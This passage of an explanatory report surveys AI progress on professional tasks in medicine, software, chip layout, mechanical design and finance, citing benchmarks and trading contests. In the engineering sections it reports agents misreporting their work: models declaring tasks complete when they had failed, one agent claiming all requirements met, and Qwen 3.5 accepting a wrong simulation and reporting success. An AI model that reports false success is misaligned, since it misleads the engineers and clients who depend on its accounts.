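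Rewards for individual steps need careful adjustment. In the dosing task, where the best strategy asks about 2.8 questions, the agent asked 1.2 with a small credit for reducing uncertainty and 4.1 with a large one. With a credit in between, it asked 2.7, but its average score was slightly lower than with no credit. Reducing uncertainty is also an imperfect measure of a question's usefulness, because an informative answer may not change the treatment.

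The simulator also limits what a model can learn. Murphy and Saenz's simulated patients never forget a symptom or contradict their records. Hua and colleagues tried to make theirs more realistic. If their diagnostic model requests a test that the real patient had, the simulator returns the real result. Otherwise it looks up the disease in a database that links 1,629 diseases to 465 laboratory markers, and a language model writes a plausible result. These generated results will tend to be typical of the disease, so a model trained on them may learn too little about patients with atypical results.

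### Do gains in mathematics and code carry over?

Developers would need these substitutes less if training on problems with exact answers also made models better at everything else. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested whether it does, using a model with 4 billion weights. They trained copies of the model with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the reward. They tested conversation with AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which a judging model compares the trained model's answers with those of a reference model.

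| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, exact check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Questions from many subjects, reference answers | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics improved coding almost as much as any other training did, although the problems contained almost no programming. It also improved conversation, but much less than training directly with a reward model did. Another model of the same size was trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, but it didn't close the gap, scoring about 30% and 65% on the two conversation tests.

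Some of the improvement in conversation may have been easy to get. Before this training, the model had learned to continue text but had little practice in answering people, so almost any training might have made its replies more orderly. The conversation tests may also favour the reward model, because both reflect people's preferences. Longer or better-formatted answers don't explain the whole difference, because the scores were still 77.0% to 62.8% on a version of Arena-Hard that adjusts for style.

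Training on conversation carried over to mathematics better than the reverse. The model trained on conversation never saw a correct answer to a mathematics problem during reinforcement learning, yet it did nearly as well on mathematics as the model trained on it. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned something about correct reasoning. Another possibility is that both kinds of training mostly drew out abilities the model had already acquired from text, a view that Ball reports from other research on reasoning.

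Holding a good conversation is very different from producing a sound valuation or a safe treatment plan. Yin and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion weights, far smaller than the leading systems, and didn't test professional tasks. Their results make it likely that some of the progress in mathematics and code carries over to work without exact answers, but also give developers a reason to keep paying experts for rubrics and comparisons.

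## How far has AI mastered engineering?

Engineering includes some of the easiest professional work to check and some of the hardest. A computer can run new software in seconds, and it can estimate the wiring of a chip or the stress in a metal part in minutes or hours, but it can't determine whether a client will be happy with the finished machine. If easy checks make a skill learnable, AI should be furthest ahead in software and weakest on whole products whose requirements are unclear.

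### Software

Programmers write tests that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, uses such tests to grade AI agents. It draws on bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects, along with the changes programmers made in response. An agent receives the old code and a description of the problem, and may edit any of the code. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Those that failed before the real fix must now pass, and those that passed before must still pass, which guards against fixes that break something else.

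Tests can grade code without an expert judge, but the score is reliable only if the tests are. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems that people had already screened for quality. Of the 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Because faulty tests lower scores while remembered solutions raise them, nobody can correct the published results by adding or subtracting a few points.

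A measurable goal such as speed avoids some of this trouble. Google's AlphaEvolve, which also worked on packing hexagons, uses language models to rewrite programs. In 2025, Google reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for assigning jobs to the machines in its data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

A program can pass every test and still be bad engineering. Suppose an online shop wants a discount for returning customers, and the tests cover only five customers. An agent could pass with code that searches the shop's entire order history at every purchase. If the search takes a millisecond with 1,000 past orders, it would take 100 seconds with 100 million. The agent might also copy the same lines into six files, so that anyone changing the discount later has to find and edit all six. Somebody who thinks of the speed problem can write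 a test for it, but it is much harder to test whether the code will be easy to change in three years, or whether the shop needed the discount.

### Chip layout

Chip designers also have a score that a computer can calculate, but this did not settle whether AI was better than older methods.

In 2021, Mirhoseini and her colleagues at Google reported that reinforcement learning could place a chip's macros, which are memory blocks and other large components. Their program, later named AlphaChip, places one macro at a time, and conventional software arranges the small logic gates around them. The program can practise on other designs (pre-training) before it starts on a new chip. The team claimed that AlphaChip produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts in power use, speed and area. Google used it for its own AI chips.

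Critics asked whether it beat simulated annealing, an optimisation method from the 1980s. Annealing makes small random changes to a layout and keeps every change that improves the score. It also accepts a change that worsens the score by Δ with probability

e^(−Δ/T),

where the "temperature" T falls during the search. When T is 1, it accepts a change with Δ = 1 about 37% of the time; when T has fallen to 0.2, it does so less than 1% of the time. Accepting some bad changes early on keeps the search from getting stuck in a mediocre layout.

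Some Google researchers argued in 2022 that annealing did better than the new method. Andrew Kahng and his colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, then rebuilt parts of the method that Google had not released and tested it on public chip designs. They reported in 2023 that annealing usually scored better, and that commercial layout software generally did better too. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, added in 2024 that the original paper had left out data and details needed to reproduce it.

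Anna Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied for the Google team in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), objecting that Kahng's team had skipped pre-training, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many graphics processors, and stopped before training had levelled off. The public designs also used older manufacturing technology than Google's chips. Kahng's team had pointed out that it couldn't repeat the pre-training because Google had not released the designs used for it. The journal *Nature*, which had published the 2021 paper and later attached a warning to it, let the paper stand and published an addendum in September 2024. By then Google had used AlphaChip for three further generations of its AI chips.

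Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that it is useful. It doesn't show that AlphaChip beats well-tuned annealing with the same computing power, because most of the evidence for the full method comes from private designs, and the public tests left out part of the method. Playing 100 games can show which of two Go programs is stronger. To compare chip design methods, researchers would first have to agree on the designs, the computing budget and the amount of training. They would also need slow commercial software to measure the final power use and speed, since the wiring estimates that AlphaChip trains on are only rough substitutes.

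### Redesigning a stent in fifteen simulations

Simulating a metal part that bends permanently can take hours, so an optimiser may get only a dozen or so attempts. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could do well with so few. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a magnesium stent, a small tube of zigzag struts that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. When a balloon expands the stent inside the vessel, the metal strains most at the bends of the struts. Magnesium is less ductile than the alloys in permanent stents, so damage begins at these bends.

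The agent had to reduce the strain level that only the worst tenth of the 60 bends exceed. Within small tolerances, the expanded stent had to stay as wide inside as the original, shorten no more and use no more metal. The agent could change about 1,650 numbers that define the shape, but it had only fifteen simulations, including one of the original design. Some classical optimisers would need at least one simulation per number just to get started, which would take more than four months at two hours each.

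The agent worked in rounds of up to three designs. After each round, it received the strain at every bend and could analyse the full results with its own code. In the first round it tried three different concepts, and the best one cut the strain measure by 24%. Later rounds refined this concept, and the best design's strain measure was 32% below the original's. The work took 35 hours and cost $19 in model use. The agent usually gave whole families of bends the same shape, so most of its designs could be described with 27 to 40 numbers instead of 1,650. AlphaGo's networks similarly made Go manageable by leaving only a few moves worth considering.

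For comparison, Starostina and colleagues ran Tosca, a commercial program that improves a part by shifting its surface a little after each simulation. With the same budget, Tosca cut the strain by 10% and then stopped improving. It reached 20% below the original part's strain when it started from a simple fix that the agent had proposed in a single reply. Tosca refines a shape well, but it can't lengthen the struts' legs or change other proportions.

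The comparison is somewhat unfair to Tosca, which was minimising peak stress and did not account for the limits on width and shortening. Starostina and colleagues tried two set-ups closer to the real objective, and neither beat the original design, but they acknowledge that an expert might succeed with a different set-up. The agent's result is also based on two runs with one model, and the original stent was an openly published research design. There might be much less to improve in a leading commercial stent.

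Astra was trained on a lot of text about stents, so the researchers tested whether it was using the simulations at all. They went back to an earlier point in the run and swapped the strain results between bends. The agent then named 18 bends it predicted would be the most strained in its next designs. Fourteen were among the five worst bends in the false results, and only one was among the five worst in the true results. The agent's first idea seems to have come from its training, but its later changes to individual bends depended on the simulation results. The experiment had only two repeats for each condition.

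The researchers also tried one of Tosca's own example problems, a flat plate with a hole, which should suit the program. Four language models had three runs each, again with fifteen simulations per run. They could adjust up to 26 numbers to reduce the peak stress at the edge of the hole.

| Method | Reduction in peak stress |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 46–47% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40–45% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 33–40% |
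| Mistral Large 4 | 27–39% |
| Tosca | 36% |
| Bayesian optimisation of two numbers | 27% |

Nine of the twelve runs beat Tosca. Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to estimate which design to try next. It could change only the hole's height and width, because fifteen simulations are too few for it to handle 26 numbers.

Bayesian optimisation was a serious competitor on a smaller problem, a single bend with four adjustable numbers. It reduced the strain by 8.6% to 15.4%, while the language models' completed sessions achieved 10.1% to 22.3%. Only one of the six models met the standard that the researchers had set in advance, which was to beat Bayesian optimisation's typical result in two of three sessions. As with AlphaChip, an older method can be hard to beat when the problem suits it. Language models have a clearer advantage when a design's adjustable numbers far outnumber the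 simulations that researchers can run.

### From a good shape to a working machine

Testing a machine means checking that it does several things in the right order, not just measuring one number such as a stent's strain. *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on FunCADBench, a set of 46 requests for mechanisms such as clamps, ratchets, a combination lock and a music box. Each request describes what the machine must do but leaves the mechanism open, so designs can't be checked against a single correct answer. For example, an alarm clock may run on a spring or a falling weight, and a test that winds the spring is useless for a clock with a weight.

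Zhang and colleagues therefore gave every request a general test and had a second agent adapt it to each design by finding the handle to turn, the place to hang the load and the movement to measure. A physics simulator ran the test, and a separate check looked for parts that pass through each other. Each model had three hours per mechanism, with no limit on revisions. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded on 32 of the 46 mechanisms, Astra on 22, Grok 4.6 on 19 and Kimi K3 on 14. Of the 15 most complex mechanisms, Fable succeeded on five, Astra on one and the others on none.

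The researchers then varied how much help two of the models received.

| Help during design | Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements only | 1 of 46 | 3 of 46 |
| Requirements and a simulator | 8 of 46 | 10 of 46 |
| Full tests, but only pass or fail reported | 0 of 46 | 8 of 46 |
| Full tests with detailed results | 22 of 46 | 19 of 46 |

A simulator was much less useful when the agents had to decide what to test. Astra ran its alarm clock's timekeeping mechanism for ten simulated minutes and tested the striker separately, but never tried setting the alarm, letting it go off and stopping it in sequence. In the finished clock, a wheel collided with the alarm lever. Detailed results helped because they showed what to repair. A gripper designed by Fable held an object once but let it tip over on release, so the gripper closed on nothing at the second attempt. Fable widened the gripper's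 pads and the support under the object, and the next version passed. Astra's zero with pass-or-fail results is partly due to runs that it ended early.

*Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Zou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at Astra's work in computer-aided design (CAD), which engineers use to build three-dimensional models of parts. Astra built 12 models from written descriptions, and all of them met every requirement on the researchers' lists. But some had gaps where parts should join, or drive components that couldn't transmit motion because they weren't connected to anything. The lists didn't say that parts must join or that drive components must be connected, because an engineer would take this for granted. In three other cases, Astra had to model several parts from drawings so that they would fit together, and only one of the three sets could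 be assembled.

CAD models also have to remain correct when an engineer changes them. An engineer who makes a housing deeper expects its mounting holes to stay open, which requires the model to record how the holes depend on the housing. Astra rebuilt 11 existing parts as editable models. Five contained invalid shapes, so the researchers tested only the other six, changing ten dimensions in each, one at a time. The models passed 52 of the 60 tests, but only four models passed all ten of theirs. In one of the other two, making the housing deeper filled in the holes.

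### Working in engineers' own programs

Engineers rarely finish a project in one program. They may draw a part in one, simulate it in another and prepare the machining instructions in a third. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,301 tasks in 26 professional programs, covering work such as mechanical parts, buildings and circuit boards, and tests seven models on 306 of them. An automatic checker opens and measures the files an agent produces. Most tasks are pass or fail. In optimisation tasks, a design earns a quality score only if it meets every engineering constraint.

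Claude Opus 5 did best, with 44.7 points out of 100, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6. No model scored any points on 129 of the 306 tasks. The models did worst at preparing parts for manufacture, where none scored above 12.5. The evaluation did not include Astra or the Fable models.

The agents did worst on tasks that prescribed a sequence of programs, succeeding in 6 of 168 attempts. In one failure, a drawing lost its scale between programs. In another, a table had the wrong column name, so the next step couldn't use it. Gao and colleagues also gave the agents four of these tasks without prescribing the programs or the files to pass between them. Successes rose from 0 of 28 attempts to 13. This version was easier partly because the checker looked only at the final design. Still, the agents could often reach a goal by their own route when they couldn't follow the prescribed one. In a company,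 other people may need the intermediate files, so an agent can't always choose its own route.

Stronger models tended to fail by stopping too soon. GPT-5.6 Sol declared the work complete in 87% of its failures, and Opus 5 in 74%. One agent gave a mounting hole a role that didn't match the original circuit board, yet reported meeting all the requirements. Such errors are more dangerous than obvious failures because somebody has to inspect the work to find them.

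Agents had even more trouble when they could use only the screen, mouse and keyboard. *CADWorld* (Dong, Liu et al., 2026) tested them on 200 tasks in FreeCAD, a free design program. The best agent, based on GPT-5.4, completed 17.5%, while a human expert completed 87%. None of the seven agents completed any of the 20 tasks that involved machining, strength simulation or technical drawings. These models were old by late 2026. Opus 5 scored 40.5 on EngiWorld's mouse-and-keyboard tasks, which suggests progress, although the tasks differ.

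Dong and colleagues also let agents attempt 50 of the tasks by writing commands instead of using the screen. The best result was 16%, and the most common failure was a wrongly structured file. Agents often built a shape with a script, so engineers couldn't edit the steps used to make it.

### What a simulation leaves out

In most of these tests, people had prepared the simulation or the checker before the agent started. This matters because a simulator computes results from the loads, supports and materials it is given, even if those inputs are wrong.

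Starostina and colleagues tested this with a simple metal bar, for which the models had to write the whole simulation themselves. Five of the six models produced a working study in most of their sessions. The weakest, Qwen 3.5, did so in only one of nine sessions. In three others, it accepted a simulation that ran but measured the wrong thing, and reported success. One of these simulations used a material that always springs back, and another applied no force to the bar.

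Even a correctly set up strength simulation is approximate, because it divides a part into small elements, and coarse elements can hide a peak in the stress. Tosca's best design for the plate had a peak stress of 95.5 megapascals (MPa) on its own coarse model, but 109.4 MPa on a finer one. Tosca had created a sharp step in the edge of the hole that the coarse elements couldn't show. The coarse model also understated the peak stress in the agents' designs, but by less. Optimizing written answers against a weak judge carries the same risk.

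Engineers also simplify simulations to save time. The stent simulation started with the stent already in place and left out how doctors first squeeze it onto the balloon. A colleague of the researchers ran one of Astra's earlier designs through a more detailed simulation that included this step, and it still did better than the original design on the main measures. Strain was 14% lower, compared with 25% lower in the simpler simulation, and the most damaged spot had 63% less damage. But the new design also had drawbacks that the simpler simulation had not shown. A slightly larger share of the metal passed the point where damage starts to spread, squeezing the stent took about 16% more force, and some of the bends touched.

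Simulating machines with many moving parts requires bigger shortcuts. Computing the contact between individual gear teeth took Zhang and colleagues about 15 minutes for each simulated second, so their simulator can replace the teeth with a formula for the force between the gears. They warn that friction, misalignment and small manufacturing errors can determine whether real parts slide or jam. They printed and assembled several of the designs but didn't measure how often the machines worked.

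Rare failures are hard to find even in tests of real parts. If one casting in 10,000 has a dangerous flaw, a test of 1,000 castings will miss the problem about 90% of the time. No simulation can test for a requirement the client never mentioned. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark needs explicit goals, whereas real customers often bring open-ended projects, and engineers first have to find out what those customers want.

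### One bracket, from request to finished part

Suppose a company asks for a bracket to hold a 12-kilogram pump on a truck. An engineer estimates that bumps will load the bracket with up to five times the pump's weight, which is 12 × 9.81 × 5, or 589 newtons. The pump's centre is 100 millimetres from the bolts, so the bending moment M is 58,900 newton-millimetres. For a flat arm of width b and thickness t, the greatest bending stress is

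6M / (b × t²).

If the arm is 40 millimetres wide and the stress may not exceed 100 MPa, the arm must be at least 9.4 millimetres thick. An agent can do this calculation instantly, and it can use a simulator to look for a lighter shape that carries the same load.

Now suppose the truck drives on rough tracks, where the load reaches eight times the pump's weight and the stress rises to 160 MPa. The engineer did every calculation correctly but used the wrong load. If the bracket's life falls with the fifth power of the stress, a bracket meant to last ten years will last about one.

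| Step | Automatic check? | What a check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what the client needs | No | A mechanic must be able to reach the pump |
| Set the loads and limits | Partly, against measurements from trucks | Roads on which nobody took measurements |
| Model the bracket | Yes, for dimensions, valid shape and fit | Whether the model is easy to edit later, unless someone tests it |
| Set up the simulation | Partly | A load in the wrong place |
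| Reduce the weight | Yes, by simulation | Anything the simulation leaves out |
| Prepare the machining | Mostly, by simulating the cutting | Tool wear, or a part that shifts in its clamp |
| Make and inspect the part | Partly, by measuring it | Flaws inside the metal |
| Use it for ten years | No, except by waiting | – |

Reducing a part's weight is now the engineering task most like Go, because the goal is a number, the limits are clear and a failed attempt does no harm. Writing software to pass reliable tests, or making it run faster, is similar. But AlphaGo Zero played millions of games, and strength simulations are too slow to run that many times, so agents rely on what they have learned from text to choose their first designs. Chip layout also resembles a game, although researchers still dispute whether AI does it better than other methods. Modelling simple parts is becoming more like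 Go too, while machining and complicated assemblies lag well behind.

These results don't show that AI is superhuman at mechanical design. Starostina and colleagues compared their agents with other software and didn't have stent designers work on the same problem. Doing single steps well is also not enough to deliver a bracket. If an agent gets each of the first seven steps right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all seven right only 48% of the time. To do better, it has to detect its own mistakes, which it is least likely to do on steps that lack a good automatic check.

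## How far has AI mastered finance?

Almost everything in finance ends up as a sum of money, which makes it look easier to score than engineering. But that sum can reflect luck as well as skill, and some kinds of financial work involve far more luck than others. A lender predicts whether thousands of similar borrowers will repay, and later learns which ones did. Accountants, tax advisers and the bankers who build valuation models produce documents that another professional can review. An investor tries to earn more than other investors, most of whom have the same public information.

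### Defaults and fraud

A credit model takes facts about a borrower and returns *p*, the probability of default. Suppose a loan earns the bank $800 if the borrower repays and costs it $6,000 if the borrower defaults. Lending then pays on average when

800 × (1 − p) > 6,000 × p,

that is, when *p* is below 11.8%. The bank can't know which borrower will lose a job next year, but it only needs probabilities that are right on average. It gets plenty of feedback on those. With 100,000 independent loans and a default rate of 5%, two standard errors come to about 0.14 percentage points, so the bank would notice if its model had predicted 6%.

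In *Consumer credit-risk models via machine-learning algorithms* (2010), Amir Khandani, Adlar Kim and Andrew Lo used a machine-learning model to predict which of a large bank's credit-card holders would fall behind on payments. They combined customers' account transactions and credit records from January 2005 to April 2009, and estimated that cutting credit lines based on the predictions would have saved 6% to 25% of total losses. The estimate is a calculation on past data from one bank, but the data run into the financial crisis. That makes the test harder, because borrowers default together in a recession rather than independently.

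Fraud is rarer than default, so even an accurate model raises many false alarms. Suppose one card payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a model catches 90% of frauds but also flags 1% of honest payments. Among a million payments, it flags 900 frauds and 9,990 honest ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. The model is still useful because the bank can ask the customer to confirm a payment, and the reply gives the model another example to learn from. Big banks now also use language models for fraud detection, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*.

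Programs that assess loans and payments are far faster and more consistent than people. They can check a million payments a day, which no team of people could do, but they are often wrong about individual loans and payments.

### Tax returns and other documents

A reviewer can check a tax return or a valuation line by line, but may not notice what is missing. The tax part of Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a family of tests for AI agents, includes many such omissions. Its 50 assignments come with 1,789 files, including old returns, contracts, payroll records and a photograph of a handwritten receipt. Tax professionals wrote the assignments and the rubrics. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the rubric's criteria.

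Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, passing 10.8% of the time, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 9.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.2%. If each model made five attempts at every assignment, these rates are 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250, and those counts are too close to rank the three. Surge AI sells training data and experts' services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing what models can't yet do.

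The pass mark also makes the agents' work look worse than it is on average. Suppose an assignment has 20 criteria and an agent meets each of them 82% of the time, independently. It will meet 19 or more only about 10% of the time. Agents with low pass rates may therefore still do most of the work correctly, though a client can't safely file a tax return with three or four mistakes in it.

In one assignment, Anna asks whether to sell her condominium in October 2026 or January 2027. Americans who have lived in a home for at least two of the five years before selling it can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax. Anna moved out in August 2024, so both dates qualify. But after about the end of August 2027, she will no longer have lived there for two of the previous five years. If the sale falls through and she has to start again, she could lose the exclusion. With a gain of $250,000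 and a tax rate of 15%, that would cost her $37,500.

GPT-6 Astra didn't mention this deadline in any of five attempts, while Opus mentioned it in all five. An answer that omits the deadline can be right about both of Anna's dates and still leave her exposed if the sale is late. A reviewer would notice the omission only by asking what happens in that case, which a good adviser does without prompting.

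Other assignments also depend on a fact the client doesn't mention. In one, the owner of an industrial company believes it operates only in Alabama, but a work log in the files shows crews in five states, so it may owe taxes in all five. Agents can also go wrong by assuming too much. Opus 5.5 told a separating couple, without checking, that they weren't legally married, and based its advice about their retirement accounts on that assumption.

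Developers can train a model to mention Anna's deadline once an expert has put it in a rubric like those in PRBench, but the next client may have a problem that no rubric includes.

### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

Document work is hard to check because a reviewer has to know what to look for. Anyone can see investment results, but they take a long time to become informative.

For comparison, suppose that a Go player wins 55% of games against a particular opponent. How many games would show that the two aren't equally strong? Over *n* games between equal players, the share of wins has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), or 0.5/√n. A lead of 0.05 is two standard errors when

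0.05 = 2 × 0.5/√n, so n = 400.

AlphaGo Zero played that many in about 21 seconds during its first training run.

Investors' gains and losses vary in size, so counting wins isn't enough. The usual measure is the Sharpe ratio,

S = (r − f) / σ,

where *r* is the average yearly return, *f* is the return on a safe investment such as short-term government debt, and σ is the standard deviation of the yearly returns. A fund that averages 12% with a standard deviation of 16%, at a time when safe debt pays 4%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. After *T* years, the average return has a standard error of σ/√T. The fund's lead over the safe investment, measured in standard errors, is therefore S × √T. Setting this equal to 2 gives

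T = (2/S)²,

or 16 years for a ratio of 0.5. Testing whether the fund beats the stock market takes the same calculation, with the market's return in place of *f*.

Looking at the results every day doesn't shorten the wait. Gundersen (2022) explains in *The Sharpe Ratio* that analysts convert a daily Sharpe ratio to a yearly one by multiplying it by √252, because a year has about 252 trading days. A yearly ratio of 0.5 is a daily ratio of only 0.031, so reaching two standard errors takes 4,032 trading days, which is again 16 years. Lo (2002) adds in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* that such conversions can go wrong, for instance when one month's return is related to the next. Even after 400 games or 16 years, about half of the players and funds with exactly this much skill would still fall short of two standard errors.

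Making many bets at once can raise the ratio and shorten the time needed to detect it. If an investor divides the money equally among *N* independent strategies, each with the same risk and a ratio of *S*, the combined ratio is S × √N. Sixteen strategies with a ratio of 0.5 have a combined ratio of 2, which takes one year to detect. But real strategies tend to lose money together. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the combined ratio is only 1.26 and detection takes two and a half years.

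Trading more often also helps if each trade is a separate bet. Suppose a trader is right 51% of the time, and wins and losses are the same size. It takes 10,000 trades for the average gain to be two standard errors above zero, which is 192 years at one trade a week but ten days at 1,000 a day. But the trader pays costs on every trade, and an edge of one percentage point may not cover them.

### Why a trading program can't learn by self-play

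A program could make unlimited trades against copies of itself in a simulated market. But a real share price, unlike a position in Go, also depends on outside events such as drug trials, elections and harvests. As *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) puts it, the world evolves independently of the trader. A program trained against its copies would learn to predict the prices those copies produce, which don't reflect such events.

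Developers can use old prices instead, but the stock market has only one history, and a century of it has just 1,200 months. Israel, Kelly and Moskowitz warn in *Can Machines “Learn” Finance?* (2020) that large, flexible models may do badly on new data because they have fitted the noise in the old data. By contrast, a network that learns from photographs can use millions of examples, and most of the information in them is signal.

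Markets also change in response to what traders learn. AQR, an investment firm that uses machine learning itself, points out in *Machine Learning Why Finance Is Different* that cats don't turn into dogs once an algorithm becomes good at recognising cats. Suppose a program finds a share worth $102 selling for $100, and every $1 million of buying raises the price by 10 cents. After $20 million of buying, no profit is left, whether one program or twenty did the buying.

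David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) measured this decay in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* They followed 97 signals that researchers had found to predict share returns. Returns from trading on them were 26% lower after the original data ended, and 58% lower after publication. The first drop suggests that some signals were partly luck. The rest probably came from investors who read the research and acted on it.

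The decay can't be complete, however. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz (1980) argued that if prices already reflected all information, nobody could earn anything by gathering it, so people would stop and prices would no longer reflect it. Prices must therefore stay wrong enough to reward those who pay to find out more. Investors can earn that reward with cheaper or better analysis, which AI may provide.

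In finance, the reward for better analysis depends on being ahead of other investors. If every fund had the same superhuman analyst, share prices would become more accurate, but none of the funds would beat the market by using it. Go players also gain no advantage against an equal opponent, but researchers can show that a new Go program is better by having it beat an old one. They can't test a trading program this way, because they can't rerun last year's market with other investors reacting to its trades as they would have done.

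### Funds that beat the market anyway

Despite all this, computers have beaten the market for long periods. The best-known case is Renaissance Technologies, founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. The journalist Gregory Zuckerman, in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), puts the average return of its Medallion fund from 1988 to 2018 at 66% a year before fees and 39% after them. Renaissance doesn't publish Medallion's results and has long kept the fund closed to outsiders, so these figures rely on Zuckerman's reporting. Even if they are somewhat too high, luck can't plausibly explain three decades of such returns.

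Medallion seems to have succeeded by making a very large number of small bets. Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, a former head of the firm, as saying that the fund was right on 50.75% of its trades. If gains and losses are the same size, an edge that small takes about 17,800 independent trades to reach two standard errors. A fund making 100,000 trades a day would make that many in just over an hour. A 2014 US Senate investigation into the fund's taxes also described huge numbers of short-lived trades.

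Renaissance did much worse when it traded more slowly. According to press reports, its funds for outside investors, which hold shares for longer, lost roughly a fifth to a third of their value in 2020, while its Medallion fund had an excellent year. Medallion is also limited in size, because larger trades move prices further.

Published research also supports a modest edge for machines. Chicago Booth Review's *Is There a Ceiling for Gains in Machine-Learned Arbitrage?* describes a study in which Gu, Kelly and Xiu gave learning programs almost 100 characteristics of each share. The programs forecast better than traditional methods, and the most useful characteristics were price trends, liquidity and volatility. Kelly was among the researchers who warned about fitting noise, so he evidently considers noise a serious but not insurmountable obstacle.

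### Language models as traders

Specialised trading programs look for small regularities in large amounts of data. A language model can also read the news and explain its decisions. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether these abilities let it trade profitably.

*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) simulated trading in 20 large American companies. Yu and colleagues used live prices from the stock market and from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events such as a ceasefire or a rise in interest rates. Nof1, a start-up, gave models real money to trade in a contest called Alpha Arena, first in cryptocurrencies and later in technology shares. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Jackson Wang, 2026) ran longer simulations, the first with Chinese shares and the second with shares in 56 large American companies.

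| Test | Set-up | Period | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Simulated, $100,000 | 82 trading days, March–June 2025 | −2.8% to +2.5%; holding all 20 shares earned 0.4% |
| Yu and colleagues, shares | Live prices, 15 US companies | 50 trading days, August–October 2025 | +1.8% to +6.3% |
| Yu and colleagues, Polymarket | Live prices, ten events | The same 50 days | −58% to +21%; 17 of 21 models lost money |
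| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrencies | Live, $10,000 per model | 17 days from 18 October 2025 | −63% to +22%; four of six models lost money |
| Alpha Arena, technology shares | Live, $10,000 per model and contest | Four contests of two weeks | 6 of 32 results in profit; about a third of the money lost |
| Zhu and colleagues | Simulated, 1 million yuan | January 2024–April 2026 | −24% to +85%; the index gained 37% |
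| Wang | Simulated, $100,000 | January–November 2026 | Averages of −0.6% to +8.1% per model; an index fund gained 12.1% |

The tests were too short to show much in either direction. The best model in Yu and colleagues' share test had a high yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.64, but over 50 trading days that is only about 1.2 standard errors above zero. All 21 models in that test made money, most likely because the market rose. The first Alpha Arena contest lasted 17 days, so a model would have needed a ratio above 9 to reach two standard errors. According to Asianet Newsable, Nof1 itself cautioned that the early results might be luck.

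The rankings also change from test to test. Alibaba's Qwen won the first Alpha Arena contest with a gain of 22.3% and DeepSeek came second, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. In a six-week live test described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, Qwen came first again, but DeepSeek came last with a loss of 15.1%. Two versions of Qwen lost more than half their money in the Polymarket test. Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between models' results on Polymarket and their results in shares.

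Results like these can support opposite headlines. Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that most models struggle to beat buying and holding, yet eight of the 13 models they tested earned a higher return than that strategy. Most of the eight beat it by less than two percentage points, and the returns of one leading model, Kimi K2, had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across runs in the same set-up. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that agents often beat buying and holding in live markets, but one type of agent trading Tesla shares gained 22% with one language model and lost 39% with another.

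Frequent losses across contests are stronger evidence than any single ranking. The median model made a profit in only two of 11 public trading contests surveyed by the blog Flat Circle, according to Business Standard. Jay Azhang, the founder of Nof1, thinks the models trade too often and bet the wrong amounts. Zhu and colleagues' results fit his point about frequent trading, since the four models that traded most were the four that earned least.

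### When the model remembers the test

Simulations can cover years instead of weeks, but a language model may have been trained on text about those years, in which case it can appear to forecast events that it is recalling. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any market data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have scored 53%.

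Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by testing the models only on months after their training data ended, which makes the test short. Zhu and colleagues instead hid company names and dates. With the names visible, one model bought an oil company's shares and described the company as a defensive blue-chip, although the only data it was given were prices and trading volumes. When the researchers hid the names but left the numbers unchanged, the model did not trade in any of the 25 cases. They also asked ten models to identify the hidden companies, and none named more than 3% of them correctly on the first attempt.

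Simulations can also use future news by mistake in a simpler way. Many match headlines to prices by date, so a headline from 16:05 influences a trade at the 16:00 closing price. Wang tested a rule that buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. The rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines by date, but lost 0.07% when Wang matched them by the minute and traded at the next opening price.

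### Where the returns came from

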